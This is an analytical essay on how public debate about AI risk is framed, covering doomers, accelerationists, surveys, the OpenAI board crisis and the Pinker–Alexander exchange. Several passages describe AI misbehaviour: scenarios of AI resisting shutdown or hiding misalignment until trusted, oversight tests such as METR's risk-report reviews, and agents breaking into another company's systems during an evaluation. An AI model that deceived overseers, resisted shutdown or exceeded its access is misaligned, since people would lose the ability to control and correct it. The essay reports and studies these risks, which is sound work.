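# Alarmism and Accelerationism: How AI Safety Is Framed in Public, and How Commentary Outlets Try to Stand Between the Camps

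## The debate in outline: AI risk, framing and the two camps

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of the systems they build. It was a small field until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, journalists and politicians have often described the public argument about it as a fight between two camps. Safety advocates, whom their opponents call "doomers", warn publicly of severe risks from AI and want companies and governments to reduce them. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few restrictions. Some identify with an online movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". The Free Press reported in December 2023 that the movement grew out of late-night Twitter conversations that two anonymous users began in May 2022.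 Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with given resources, whose donors fund much AI safety work.

The two-camp picture is partly accurate, since participants do disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how likely disaster is and what would be lost by delay. But many of them fit neither camp, and the picture led much of the press to misdescribe the best-known episode in the dispute, the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

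### What each side fears

Safety advocates worry that AI could do great damage in two ways. One is misuse, in which a person gets a capable system to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its makers never intended and they cannot correct it or switch it off.

The usual illustration of loss of control is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", which Helfrich retells in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*. Someone gives a very capable machine the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. The machine works out that people might turn it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use, so it kills everyone. The story illustrates that a harmless-sounding goal offers no protection, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.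 It is not evidence that anybody will build such a machine. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who donates to safety work, summarised the argument for The Free Press as "if it's much smarter than you, it will beat you."

Extinction is the worst outcome either route could lead to. The broader term, existential risk, also covers a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects short of extinction. Many people fear misuse without thinking extinction at all likely, so a poll or headline that doesn't distinguish misuse from extinction will misstate their views.

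Accelerationists have their own fears, the first of which is losing AI's benefits. If AI will cure diseases, every year of delay means more deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has taken this argument furthest; Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, summarized it as the claim that anyone who slows AI has the blood of future generations on their hands. Accelerationists also fear concentrated power. If governments accept that AI is too dangerous for all but a handful of firms, those firms may write the rules and shut out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) attributed this worry, about Microsoft and Google in particular, to critics of AI "doom-saying". Many American accelerationists also argue that a pause binding only American laboratories would give China the economic and military lead.

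Both camps assume that AI is about to become extremely powerful. Helfrich, an ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, pointed this out in November 2023 and rejected the premise. Helfrich belongs to a third group, the present-harm critics, who prioritize the damage AI already does, such as biased outputs, the psychological toll on gig workers who clean up what models produce, and the models' water use and carbon emissions.

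### What a frame is

Disputants who share most of their facts can still tell very different stories with them. The standard account of how comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame something, Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote, is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and to do so in a way that promotes a particular reading of the matter. Salient here means easy to notice and remember. Frames do up to four jobs:

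- They define a problem.
- They name its causes.
- They pass moral judgment on whoever is responsible.
- They recommend a remedy.

Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters identified foreign civil wars as the problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the solution. A text does not have to do all four.

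A frame can change people's choices without saying anything false. Entman drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by how many people would die, with 400 certain deaths under the first, support for that option fell to 22 percent.

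A debate with two sides can still be narrow, because what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, by Entman's account, American news presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Journalists quoted people on both sides of that choice and the coverage looked balanced, but it hardly mentioned negotiation. Entman also noted that once a word becomes the usual term for a frame, anyone who uses a different word risks sounding odd or evasive. "Doomer" is well on the way to becoming such a word. However, finding a frame in a text does not show that readers absorbed it, since they bring their own beliefs to what they read.

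### One warning, told three ways

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that in about a month of tests the model had found "thousands" of high-severity flaws in widely used software, 99 percent of which had not yet been fixed. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Entrepreneur reported that Anthropic limited access to about 40 companies. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, which Quartz (2026) described as a cybersecurity initiative.

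A reporter with those facts could write an alarm story:

> An AI company has built a system, Claude Mythos, that is so dangerous that the company will not let the public use it. The system has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in the software the world depends on, and nearly all of them are still unpatched. Attackers could use the same skill to break into power grids and hospitals.

Or a progress story:

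> A new AI system has found a software flaw that human experts had missed for 27 years. Its maker is committing up to $100 million in credits to help defenders find such flaws first, and patches for some are already out.

Or a story about corporate motives:

Anthropic says its latest product is too powerful to release to the public, but it is giving Amazon, Google and Apple access. Critics, including President Trump's AI adviser, see this as a marketing strategy and an attempt to secure regulation that favors the company.

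Entman's four functions show how far apart these are.

| | Alarm | Progress | Corporate motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A machine can break into vital systems | Old software is full of hidden flaws | A company gains from public fear |
| Cause | Laboratories keep building stronger models | Human experts cannot check everything | Competition for customers and influence |
| Moral judgment | Building it was reckless | Sharing it with defenders is responsible | The warning is self-serving |
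| Remedy | Restrict such models | Get them to defenders quickly | Discount the warning |

The alarm story leaves out that Anthropic had yet to report how many of the flaws it had validated, that engineers had already patched the OpenBSD one, and that the company hopes to eventually offer models of this class widely, once it has better safeguards. The progress story leaves out that 99 percent of the flaws were still open, and that a tool that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers.

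The motives story has the largest gap, because someone could read all of it without learning whether the warning was true. Whether OpenBSD has a 27-year-old flaw does not depend on what Anthropic stood to gain by announcing it. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no access because he was not among the trusted partners, judged the security risks credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off". Still, it is fair to ask about motive when outsiders cannot check a claim, which is often the case. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress no one else can see. The same companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up that progress, and critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing".

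All three stories also treat the model as a tool that someone uses. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argued that policymakers should view the model in terms of loss of control rather than only misuse. That would be a fourth story, with a different problem and different remedies.

### How the two-camp story formed

Two public letters in 2023 brought the fears of safety advocates to a mass audience. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The signatories wanted outside audits, liability for harm and new regulators, but said they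 were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Their objection to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders" would also suit an accelerationist worried about concentrated power.

The second letter was a single sentence, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety announced it on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several signatories were therefore warning about technology they were building. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* later noted that none of their companies had paused its own work.

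That article appeared during the event that fixed the two camps in the public mind, the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back. The board had given no details, and reporters explained the dismissal by ideology. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023), published in the Washington Post the day after the firing, presented it as a sign of wider division. The Economist admitted that the reasons were unclear, then described a divide between "doomers" and "boomers". NPR's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* used both labels and spoke of a "culture war". The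 Free Press described a fight over "the soul of Silicon Valley", with Altman as the poster boy of e/acc, a label he did not use. The Daily Beast went furthest, stating that the ouster "was not about misconduct". A few writers were more cautious. Quillette (2023), for example, attributed the story of one tribe voting the other off the island to the "more lurid accounts".

Later evidence suggests a different reason for the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review found that the decision followed from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that the board's original statement had described its reasons accurately. This finding would be weak evidence alone, because OpenAI had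 just reinstated Altman and had an interest in it. But Helen Toner, one of the four board members who voted to dismiss him, had the opposite interest and gave much the same account. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board and blamed years of withheld information and "in some cases outright lying".

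Toner repeated the point in testimony for a 2026 trial, as did Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had also voted to remove Altman. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that Sutskever confirmed a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, who disputes that account. Sutskever and Altman had both signed the extinction statement six months before the firing, so it is hard to cast them as leaders of opposing camps.

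Safety did play some part, however. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified to doubts about whether the board could really oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Worry about AI helps explain why the directors cared so much about candour, but their complaint was not about how fast to build AI.

The camps have since gained more political weight. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable rules, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on the dangers of AI. On 15 September 2026, a week after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, described "warring camps" and a "cautious middle". AFP counted Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, among the doomers and put Altman's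 OpenAI in the middle. It still said that Altman had survived a coup in 2023 "led by safety-focused colleagues".

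## Alarmism: when a warning goes beyond the evidence

Calling someone a doomer, as AFP called Amodei, usually means accusing them of alarmism, which is warning more strongly than the available evidence supports. Nobody can detect alarmism without comparing the warning to the evidence. A geologist who gives a volcano a 60 percent chance of erupting this month is not alarmist if the instruments support that figure, but one who says 2 percent may well be if volcanoes in that condition erupt about once in ten thousand months. Someone who declares AI harmless on thin evidence makes the same mistake in the other direction.

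Applying the test means finding out exactly what the speaker claimed, including any time limit or condition, and comparing it with the evidence at the time. The first step can be hard because estimates differ in their time limits and conditions. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. McGreevy (2026) reported the estimate for Fox Business in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Repeating Williams's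 number without that condition misrepresents a warning about inaction as an unconditional prediction.

Retelling a warning can also change the outcome it describes. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke that month of "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted this under a headline about extinction, a narrower and worse outcome.

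### What people mistake for alarmism

A high probability is not alarmist in itself, as the volcano example shows. But it needs more support than a low one, so Williams has more to prove than Hubinger.

A demand for strict policy is not in itself alarmist. What someone wants governments to do depends on how likely they think disaster is, but also on what good and harm they think the policy would do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on slowing AI. They asked only for the US government's help in building tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Someone with the same beliefs about the danger could demand an immediate ban because they place less value on what AI would bring in the meantime.

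Emotional tone is also a poor guide to whether a warning is alarmist. Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", a phrase that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The 2023 extinction statement raised the same possibility in a single flat sentence. The two differ mostly in tone, so anyone who calls either one alarmist has to base that judgment on the evidence.

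Finally, people confuse alarmism with a warning that did not come true. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, and you begin with equal confidence in both. The period passes without a catastrophe. The first forecaster had given that outcome 90 percent and the second 99 percent, so your confidence in the first should fall from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 percent, which is almost no change. If the first forecaster had given the catastrophe a 99 percent chance, your confidence would fall to 1 percent. A quiet decade would therefore be strong evidence against people who were nearly certain of disaster, but very weak evidence against those who said 10 percent.

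Nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so every extinction warning that anyone can check will also have failed to come true. The fair way to judge forecasters is by the smaller predictions they make along the way, about what AI systems will be able to do and how they will behave.

### The people called doomers

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s it was internet slang for people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 a meme applied it to a bleak young man who had given up on the future. Both uses describe a fatalist, so the word is a poor fit for people who campaign for laws, because a fatalist would see no point in campaigning.

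AI researchers half-jokingly use the term p(doom) for the probability someone assigns to an existential catastrophe from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists several such estimates, as do Alexander's essay and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a global halt to the race. The table also lists the policies that five well-known people have asked for. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for about two decades. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit to warn about AI.

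| | Stated probability | Policy demand |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No figure; "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI under current conditions is that everyone dies (March 2023) | An indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, backed by force if necessary (March 2023) |
| Hinton | 10 to 50 percent (after leaving Google in 2023) | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support (October 2025) |
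| Bengio | 20 percent that it "turns out catastrophic" (2023) | A six-month pause (March 2023), then the same ban as Hinton (October 2025) |
| Amodei | 10 to 25 percent (2023) | A coordinated slowing of AI progress (2026) |
| Kokotajlo | About 80 percent (as Alexander reported it in October 2026) | Protection for AI company staff who warn the public (June 2024) |

These numbers measure different things. Alexander reports Kokotajlo's as the chance that AI kills everyone. Amodei's is the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and it combines failures of the AI itself with failures of people, organizations and nations. A war fought with AI could count towards Amodei's figure but not Kokotajlo's.

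These estimates are also a poor guide to what each person demands. Kokotajlo's estimate is several times Bengio's, yet in the 2024 letter he signed, Kokotajlo asked for much less than the pause Bengio wanted. Amodei's range overlaps with Hinton's, but Amodei runs a company that builds the technology and believes that the company must stay in front for safety's sake. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei called this strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company that builds AI responsibly can raise standards for the rest. Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it at all, so a label that covers both him and Amodei conveys very little about what either believes.

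Alexander is also an awkward case. In a 2023 post explaining why he was less of a doomer than some people, he still put the chance of extinction at about one in three.

### What AI researchers expect

The main source on whether AI researchers dismiss extinction warnings is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Alexander, who is a party to the dispute, reports Grace's figures for the 2024 round, which surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 percent wanted more priority for AI safety research. If extinction warnings went far beyond the evidence, one might expect most of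 these researchers to dismiss them.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, explains the method using the near-identical 2023 round. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". 15 percent responded. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question at random:

- the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment;
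- the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes it;
- the probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the first version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

Of the researchers invited, 85 percent did not take part. If they all thought the risk was zero, the share of all invited researchers who put it at 5 percent or more would drop from about half to 7 or 8 percent. There is good reason to doubt anything so extreme, because the invitation did not mention risk. Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious motive to take part out of fear. Their median estimate was also 5 percent.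 In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Self-selection can still distort such results. When the organizers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a similar question, the median was around 50 percent.

The inconsistency of the answers is a more serious weakness. In 2023 the question about loss of control got a median of 10 percent, twice that of the broader question, although the broader outcome includes loss of control and so must be at least as probable. The forecasts of AI progress were even less consistent. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put full automation of all occupations in the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists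 such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys. The 2024 result is therefore not good evidence of a rise in concern, since one version of the question already had a median of 10 percent in 2023.

Grace concedes that reporting the result as a "risk of extinction" can also mislead, because the survey's phrase was "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presented the survey as part of effective altruism's growing interest in AI, which critics say draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any particular funder.

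Another survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. In 2024 a team at University College London polled more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they believe it is the largest such survey. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. The team also coded thousands of written answers by hand. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, one of the coders described researchers' worries as much more immediate and social than "the extinction narratives suggest".

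Both sets of results can be true. Someone may think AI will probably do more good than harm, worry mostly about misinformation, and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked for a number. The London team asked researchers what came to mind, while Grace's team asked them about one particular outcome. Grace, admittedly a competitor, points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4 percent.

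Opinion may have shifted since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published the same month, put Grace's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, so their answer reflects the existing debate more than it provides an independent opinion.

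A warning that AI has a 5 or 10 percent chance of causing something like human extinction is in line with ordinary opinion among AI researchers. An estimate of 80 percent is unusual, and anyone who makes it needs arguments that most researchers haven't heard or haven't accepted. Expert opinion is only indirect evidence, though, because these researchers know how AI works but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

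### What outside reviewers found

Examining AI systems themselves provides more direct evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The company still raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, highlights this change.

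METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

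A second review, for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On this evidence, it would have been alarmist to claim that the AI models of July 2026 were likely to cause a catastrophe, but not to claim that Anthropic was unable to demonstrate the safety of much stronger models. Reassurance based on a model's weakness stops applying as models improve, so someone can accept METR's "low" risk rating and still be frightened about 2030.

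### Why a 10 percent chance can justify alarm

Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance expects, in the everyday sense, that it won't happen. Yet with about 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of losing all of them is equivalent on average to 800 million deaths:

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000

People buy fire insurance on the same principle, even though the chance of a fire is far below one in ten. A measure that cut the risk from 10 to 9 percent would save 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations.

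Even by this calculation, a policy is justified only if it lowers the risk by enough to outweigh the harm it does. Suppose a pause would delay medical advances and so cause 50 million deaths. It would be worth having if it lowered the risk by one percentage point, which would save an expected 80 million lives, but not if it lowered the risk by only half a point, which would save 40 million. Two people who agree on the 10 percent can therefore disagree about a pause without either being alarmist or foolish.

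Critics object that the 10 percent figure has no sound basis. Insurers know how often houses burn down, but there is no record of civilizations that built superintelligence and no tested model of what would follow. These critics see a p(doom) as a feeling expressed as a number. One experiment strengthens their objection. Grace's FAQ cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. Reducing a 5 percent estimate by a factor of a million would lower the expected loss from 400 million lives to 400.

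Grace doubts that the effect would replicate. She argues that people who meant one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5. She also answers the general objection by saying that the survey refutes the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that governments have to guess anyway, because a decision to rush a technology is also a bet on how it will turn out.

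The second reply is right, but it supports less than advocates sometimes want. Not knowing the true figure doesn't justify treating it as either zero or 10 percent. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates that should prompt further analysis. The easiest policies to defend are those that would be worth adopting even if the risk were 1 percent, since they don't depend on whose estimate is better.

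### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has accused Alexander in particular of alarmism. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which one branch ends with AI exterminating humanity. In autumn 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter on 26 September, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander answered on 6 October, joking that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and Pinker published a long reply on 23 November.

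The argument for expecting extinction needs at least four premises, the first being that AI will become much more intelligent than people. Pinker objects that this premise treats intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks real intelligent systems solve some problems well and others badly, and can know only what they learn from observation and experiment.

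Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that the argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". Alexander argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. Different mental abilities tend to go together in people and other animals, and the AI models that translate best are also better at sonnets and political forecasting. Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2023 Pinker cited the simple mistakes of the AI of the day and doubted that it would "improve exponentially", but an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

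Alexander has the stronger argument here, and only Pinker's point about experiment still holds. Even a brilliant system cannot deduce whether a new pathogen will spread, and having to run experiments might slow it down or expose it. But it would not need to know everything to defeat us, just as a chess program does not.

The second premise is that such a system's goals would conflict with ours. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker answered that this confuses intelligence with ambition. He argued that humans like to dominate because evolution made them competitive, and that engineers need not build that trait into machines. The best reply, illustrated by Bostrom's paperclip story, is that even a machine with no desire for power has a reason to avoid being switched off.

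Third, the builders must fail to notice or correct the problem. Pinker mocked the idea of engineers clever enough to create a superintelligence and stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. His point was strong against the original paperclip story, but it is weaker now that METR has found one leading company's tests inadequate for ruling out misalignment and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems during an evaluation.

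"AI 2027" answers that the AI behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved". This creates a difficulty for Alexander's side, because if bad behaviour shows that an AI is dangerous and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something, no observation could count against the theory. Researchers can address this by deliberately training a model to be misaligned and checking whether their methods catch it. Anthropic's report relies partly on adversarial training experiments. If such methods reliably caught hidden misalignment, and then found none in a new model, Alexander would have reason to lower his estimate.

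The final premise is that the result would be extinction rather than a lesser disaster. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the scenario's ending, in which the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away. The details make this particular story improbable, since each one is another thing that has to happen, but Alexander's estimate covers every route to extinction. Because the killing in the story happens in 2030, an uneventful 2027 would discredit the timetable more than the estimate.

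Pinker also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. *Enlightenment Now* treated safety as a normal part of engineering, noting that nobody has a special word for building bridges that stay up. Critics who dismiss all safety work as doom-mongering ignore that people can want AI companies to test their products thoroughly without believing the products will exterminate us. But the same person can support safety work and take the risk of extinction seriously. In Grace's 2024 survey, 72 percent of researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, and over half also gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something close to it.

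Alexander and the typical researcher disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Someone who is 70 percent confident of each of the four premises, given the ones before it, would put the probability of extinction at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent, which is within Alexander's range. Confidence of 50 percent in each gives 6 percent, close to the median in Grace's 2023 survey, and 10 percent in each gives one in ten thousand.

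## Accelerationism: the case for building faster, and who makes it

Pinker thinks AI is very unlikely to exterminate us, but that alone is not a reason to build it faster. Accelerationists give three quite different reasons, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, argues from thermodynamics. Marc Andreessen argues that delay means more deaths and less wealth. Donald Trump argues mainly that a country that slows down will lose to China.

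### The argument from physics

Verdon worked on quantum computing and AI at Google X before founding Extropic, a computing hardware startup, according to the investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him (Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*). In July 2022, two months after announcing e/acc on Twitter, he posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument there runs roughly as follows:

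1. Thermodynamics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
2. Life does this better than lifeless matter, intelligent life does it better still, and a capitalist civilization, whose firms compete for resources, does it best of all.
3. Many varied competitors discover new technologies and uses for them faster than any central planner.
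4. So we should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up technology and letting markets steer it.

The physics comes from work by Jeremy England and from results known as fluctuation theorems. In its simplest form, the relevant theorem compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant of nature. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to reverse, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the theorem doesn't rank different processes, so it gives no reason to favour a city over a forest fire, both of which produce entropy.

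A larger gap in the argument is the step from what the universe does to what we should do. A reader who commented under Verdon's post imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Nobody would find that persuasive. Defenders of e/acc sometimes reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if nobody can prevent an outcome, it doesn't need a movement to hasten it. If our choices do affect the outcome, we need a reason other than thermodynamics to prefer one future to another.

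The case for competition is better. Verdon cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which he summarizes as saying that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If everyone does the same thing, there is no variation to select from, which is a reasonable worry about letting one regulator or one company control AI. But selection improves a population only if some members survive when others fail. A bad business plan ruins one firm, but safety advocates fear that an AI experiment could kill everyone, leaving no population to improve.

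Verdon also holds a view about human extinction that many other accelerationists would reject. He wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and he expects consciousness to move into machines. On this view, being replaced by machines need not be a loss if the machines were conscious. Verdon dismissed the worry that they might be unconscious "zombies", predicting that evolution would put such machines at a disadvantage. His prediction is a guess about an unsettled question, and if it is wrong, building faster as e/acc recommends could hasten a future with no conscious beings.

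### What delay costs

Andreessen's argument needs no cosmology. He set it out in two essays in 2023, the first of which appeared in June on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, which backs AI companies and also spends on politics. The second, in October, was more sweeping. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argued in these steps:

1. Economic growth makes lives longer and better, and it has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology.
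2. Population is falling across the developed world and natural resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology.
3. AI is a "universal problem solver" that could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.
4. Therefore "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and letting people die for want of an AI that someone prevented "is a form of murder".

He also cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value. If so, a slowdown mostly hurts the public rather than the companies.

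A writer for 404 Media objected that Andreessen was "fighting a strawman", since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. The objection has some merit. Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, took Andreessen's main point to be "substantive optimism" about technology and growth, which many safety advocates share. But such optimism has no bearing on whether to pause AI for six months. Andreessen goes much further when he lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology and life.

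The trouble is the word "any". About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 6 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by

6,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075,

or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if AI would abolish death entirely, the delay would have to reduce the risk by only 0.75 points. So a person who puts the risk at 5 percent, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a sixth of it, should accept the delay on Andreessen's own terms.

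Andreessen's first answer is that there is no risk, because AI "doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system doesn't have to be alive to work persistently towards an outcome nobody wanted, as agents did when they broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation. His second answer is to ask safety advocates what evidence would prove them wrong. That is a fair question, but he should answer it too, and it is hard to think what would count against his toaster comparison if the break-in doesn't.

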